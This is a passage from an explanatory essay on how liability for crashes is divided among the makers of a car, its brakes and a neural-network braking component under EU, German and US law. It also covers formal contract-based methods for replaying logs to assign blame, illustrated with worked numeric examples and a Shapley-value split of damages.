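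Germany's act goes furthest on evidence because it lets a court order disclosure from firms that nobody has sued, including suppliers of parts and software. A passenger who sues only the vehicle maker could obtain documents about the network from its developer, although the developer can refuse to reveal trade secrets. If the developer fails to comply, the court may impose penalties but doesn't presume a defect, because that rule applies only to defendants. The court can appoint an expert to examine sensitive material, such as source code or training data, before the other side sees it. This also keeps two manufacturers in the same lawsuit from learning each other's secrets.

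### The American rule for component sellers

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many courts look to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts may follow it or not. Under its section 5, the seller of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in either of two situations:

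- the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm;
- the seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective and that defect causes the harm.

Suppose a sound network is installed in a car whose brakes are too weak for it. In America, a developer that sold the network out of context, with a clear manual, would normally not be liable. A developer whose engineers helped choose the brakes and set the threshold might be, even if the network had no defect, but the injured person has to prove that the developer took part in those decisions. In the EU, the developer is liable only if the component is defective, and it can avoid liability by proving that the car's design or the vehicle maker's instructions were to blame.

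An integrator can check a contract's assumptions more reliably with the developer's help, but the American rule may discourage developers from cooperating because helping increases their risk of liability. The Restatement's comments reduce this problem, since neither giving technical advice about a component nor building it to the buyer's specifications amounts by itself to substantial participation.

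An injured person is generally in a weaker position under American law than under the directive. American courts disagree on when software counts as a product, and a design-defect claim usually requires proof that a reasonable alternative design existed. Many states have also limited joint liability, so a claimant may have to collect each firm's share separately and lose the share of any firm that is bankrupt.

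### Replaying the log

To divide a loss, the firms need to know whose breach caused the crash. They can start by finding out who broke a contract. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* gives a small example with three components. The system's output o should be at most 2, but the log shows 3:

| Component | Promise | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a is at most 2 | a = 2 |
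| 2 | b is at most 3, if its input j is between 0 and 2 | b = 7, j = 1 |
| 3 | o is at most a, if a and b are both at most 5 | o = 3 |

Component 3 produced the bad output, but it had received a higher value of b than it was supposed to handle. The algorithm traces that value to component 2, whose own assumption was satisfied, and so identifies component 2 as responsible. An investigator who looked only at the last component would have wrongly blamed component 3.

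Finding a breach doesn't establish that it caused the harm, as the weak brakes at the start showed. Gregor Gössler and Daniel Le Métayer worked on this problem with Jean-Baptiste Raclet in *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation* (2010), and the two of them extended it in *A General Framework for Blaming in Component-Based Systems* (2015). They replace one component's faulty behaviour with correct behaviour and ask whether the harm would still have occurred. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) explains that the method treats each component as a black box with its own contract, so an investigator doesn't need the network's weights. In outline it works like this:

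1. Collect a log of what each component received and sent.
2. For each component that broke its contract, find the longest opening part of its log that still conforms.
3. Keep that part and replace the rest with behaviour that the contract allows.
4. Adjust whatever the faulty behaviour had affected in the other components.
5. Check whether the system's requirement is still violated.

The fourth step is the hard one. According to *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015), Wang and colleagues showed with a counterexample that the early method missed some causes because it did not fully capture one component's effect on another. Gössler and colleagues then changed the method to replace every part of the log that the fault might have affected.

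For a car, this means one can't insert an earlier brake command and leave the rest of the log unchanged. If the car had braked earlier, it would have been slower and further from the obstacle, and the camera would have taken different pictures. Someone has to recalculate the motion with a model of the vehicle, and the result is only as good as that model, as the highway simulator's coarse time steps showed.

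The contract may also permit several kinds of correct behaviour. If it lets a network brake at 43 m or earlier, braking at 60 m might avoid a crash that braking at 43 m would not. It seems fair to judge liability by the latest braking the contract permits, because the developer promised nothing better.

*Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems (Extended Abstract)* (Dimitrova, 2019) also covers the case where investigators have only the components' specifications and want to know which set of components is liable. This restriction is realistic when several suppliers refuse to share their code.

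*Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (2023) proves that a contract can be violated even though neither party did anything wrong. This can happen when clauses conflict. Suppose one clause requires full braking at 43 m and another forbids hard braking when a vehicle is close behind. If both apply at once, the network breaks one of them whatever it does. The paper also shows that a violation always leads to blame if the contract contains no such conflicts and no impossible demands. When one of these flaws causes a violation in a car, the fault would lie with whoever wrote the clauses, and that person doesn't appear in the log.

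### Evidence agreed in advance

Firms are more likely to agree on the meaning of a log before a crash than afterwards. This was the idea behind LISE, a French project that brought together lawyers and computer scientists. *Liability Issues in Software Engineering* (Le Métayer et al., 2011) describes the project using an electronic signature system that several firms contribute to. The firms specify precisely which failures may occur, what evidence will count and how they will share liability for each kind of failure. After an incident, an analyst checks the logs against these definitions.

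The project also examined who should keep the logs. A firm that controls the only record of its own component could alter or delete it. Such control caused difficulty after the Williston crash, when only Tesla could read much of the car's data. The agreement for the 43-metre contract could require the car to store the measured gap, the time of the brake command and the deceleration, with copies that neither firm can change alone.

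Formal clauses of this kind are good evidence in a dispute over recourse, because both firms accepted them. They have much less weight against an injured person. A court deciding whether the car was defective may read the specification, but it does not have to treat a network as safe just because the network met the specification. Precise clauses can also be wrong, for example by omitting a kind of failure. If that failure occurs, the firms have to argue their dispute under ordinary law.

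### Weak brakes, a late network, or both

The table below shows the replay for three versions of the 43-metre example. In each, the sensor overestimates the distance by 1 m and the brakes take hold after 0.1 s, both just within the limits. The weak brakes deliver 4 m/s², and the late network commands braking at 38 m.

| | Weak brakes | Late network | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance left when the brakes take hold | 40 m | 35 m | 35 m |
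| Impact speed | 8.9 m/s | 7.1 m/s | 11.0 m/s |
| Impact speed with correct brakes | 0 | 7.1 m/s | 7.1 m/s |
| Impact speed with a correct network | 8.9 m/s | 0 | 8.9 m/s |
| Impact speed with both correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only the brakes are weak, correct brakes would have prevented the crash, whereas another network that met the same contract might not have. The injured person can claim from the vehicle maker whenever the car was defective. Whether anyone else pays depends on why the brakes were weak. If the brake supplier delivered parts below its specification, it is liable too, and the vehicle maker can seek recourse against it. If the vehicle maker ordered 4 m/s² brakes and received them, the error is in the car's design. In both situations, the developer can rely on its manual unless a court finds that brakes this weak were common enough that the network should have been designed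 to allow for them.

Liability is simpler to assign when the network brakes late. The developer broke its guarantee while every assumption held, and a network that braked at 43 m would have stopped the car. The developer and the vehicle maker are both liable to the injured person, and the vehicle maker has a strong claim to recover what it pays from the developer, unless it waived recourse or asked for the lower threshold.

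When both components fail, correcting either one alone does not prevent the crash. Testing only whether the crash would have happened without a given breach therefore clears both suppliers, which is absurd. Gössler and Le Métayer also use the converse test of whether a component's fault would have been enough to cause the crash if all the others had behaved correctly. Each fault here meets that test. Many legal systems similarly make an exception for two independently sufficient causes and count both as causes. The directive leaves the details to national law.

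This is less of a problem for the injured person, because both faulty components are in the same car. The crash would not have happened if the car as a whole had worked as it should, so the vehicle maker can't avoid liability by blaming one supplier and then the other.

The developer might still argue that braking late did not breach its guarantee, because the brakes were too weak, which made its assumption false. A contract that specifies times, like those for cruise control and lane keeping, rules out this argument, because nothing had yet gone wrong when the measured gap reached 43 m. The brake supplier is also in breach, because its guarantee depended on the road's grip and not on when the command arrived.

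Two small faults can also cause a crash together that neither would cause alone. Suppose the sensor is exact, but the network brakes late, at 42 m, and the brakes deliver only 4.9 m/s². With either fault alone, the car still stops in time. With both, it has 40 m left, needs 40.8 m and hits the obstacle at about 2.8 m/s. Both breaches caused the crash, because correcting either component would have prevented it.

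None of this determines how much each supplier should contribute. The firms could agree on a formula, such as one based on the square of the impact speed, which is proportional to the energy of the collision. That square is 120 in the version with both larger faults, 80 with weak brakes alone and 50 with a late network alone. The weak brakes add 80 if counted first and 70 if counted second, an average of 75. The network adds 50 or 40, an average of 45. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values. If the firms split damages of €900,000 in proportion to them, the brake supplier would pay €562,500 and the developer €337,500. Such a formula is transparent, but it does not account for carelessness. A court might give a larger share to a developer that had known about the late braking for months.

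A court may also focus more on the injury than on the crash. If the passenger would have been unhurt in a collision at 7.1 m/s but not in one at 8.9 m/s, correct brakes would have prevented the injury, but a correct network would not have. The replay then shows only the brake fault as a cause of the injury, even though either fault alone was enough to cause a crash.

### Assumptions that no vehicle can meet

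A developer could try to avoid liability by assuming too much. Its manual might require brakes that always deliver 9 m/s², a sensor without error and a computer without delay. Under those conditions a car at 20 m/s stops in 22.2 m, so a network that starts braking 23 m from an obstacle can be proved safe. An ordinary car with the same network and the tolerances of the 43-metre example would hit the obstacle at about 14.1 m/s (51 km/h). The developer could then show a valid proof and say that the vehicle maker had failed to satisfy the assumptions.

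This would probably not work against an injured person in the EU. The recitals state that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe and that a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as lapses of concentration. A developer that sells a braking network to carmakers can foresee that they will put it in cars with ordinary brakes. The defence based on the car's design also fits badly, because a crash is hard to attribute to one car's design if no other design would have satisfied the manual either. American law on warnings is similar. Under the Restatement's comments, a safer design is preferable to a warning where the designer can reasonably remove the danger.

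Between the firms, the objection is stronger. A carmaker that signs a purchase agreement with an impossible assumption may lose its recourse, and courts are less inclined to protect a large company from terms it signed. This is partly fair, because the carmaker could have read the manual and refused. Customers who check should also avoid a developer whose assumptions nobody can meet, but Moore's complaint about unread safety manuals suggests that some don't check. A small integrator may lack both the engineers to check the assumptions and the bargaining power to object to them.

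The victim can also lose out when the vehicle maker is insolvent and the developer is the only solvent defendant. If the developer's defence succeeds, the victim receives nothing unless another firm is liable or the country has a compensation fund.

Assumptions that are demanding but possible are harder to judge than absurd ones. A car with good tyres, kept in good repair, could meet a manual's requirement of 5.5 m/s² deceleration on wet roads, but many owners would not maintain it that well. No court has yet decided under the new directive whether such an assumption is a fair condition for the integrator or a defect in the network. A developer that wants to avoid being the test case could also offer a more cautious threshold for weaker brakes, like that of the network that brakes at 53 m. It could then argue much more easily that the integrator had a real choice.
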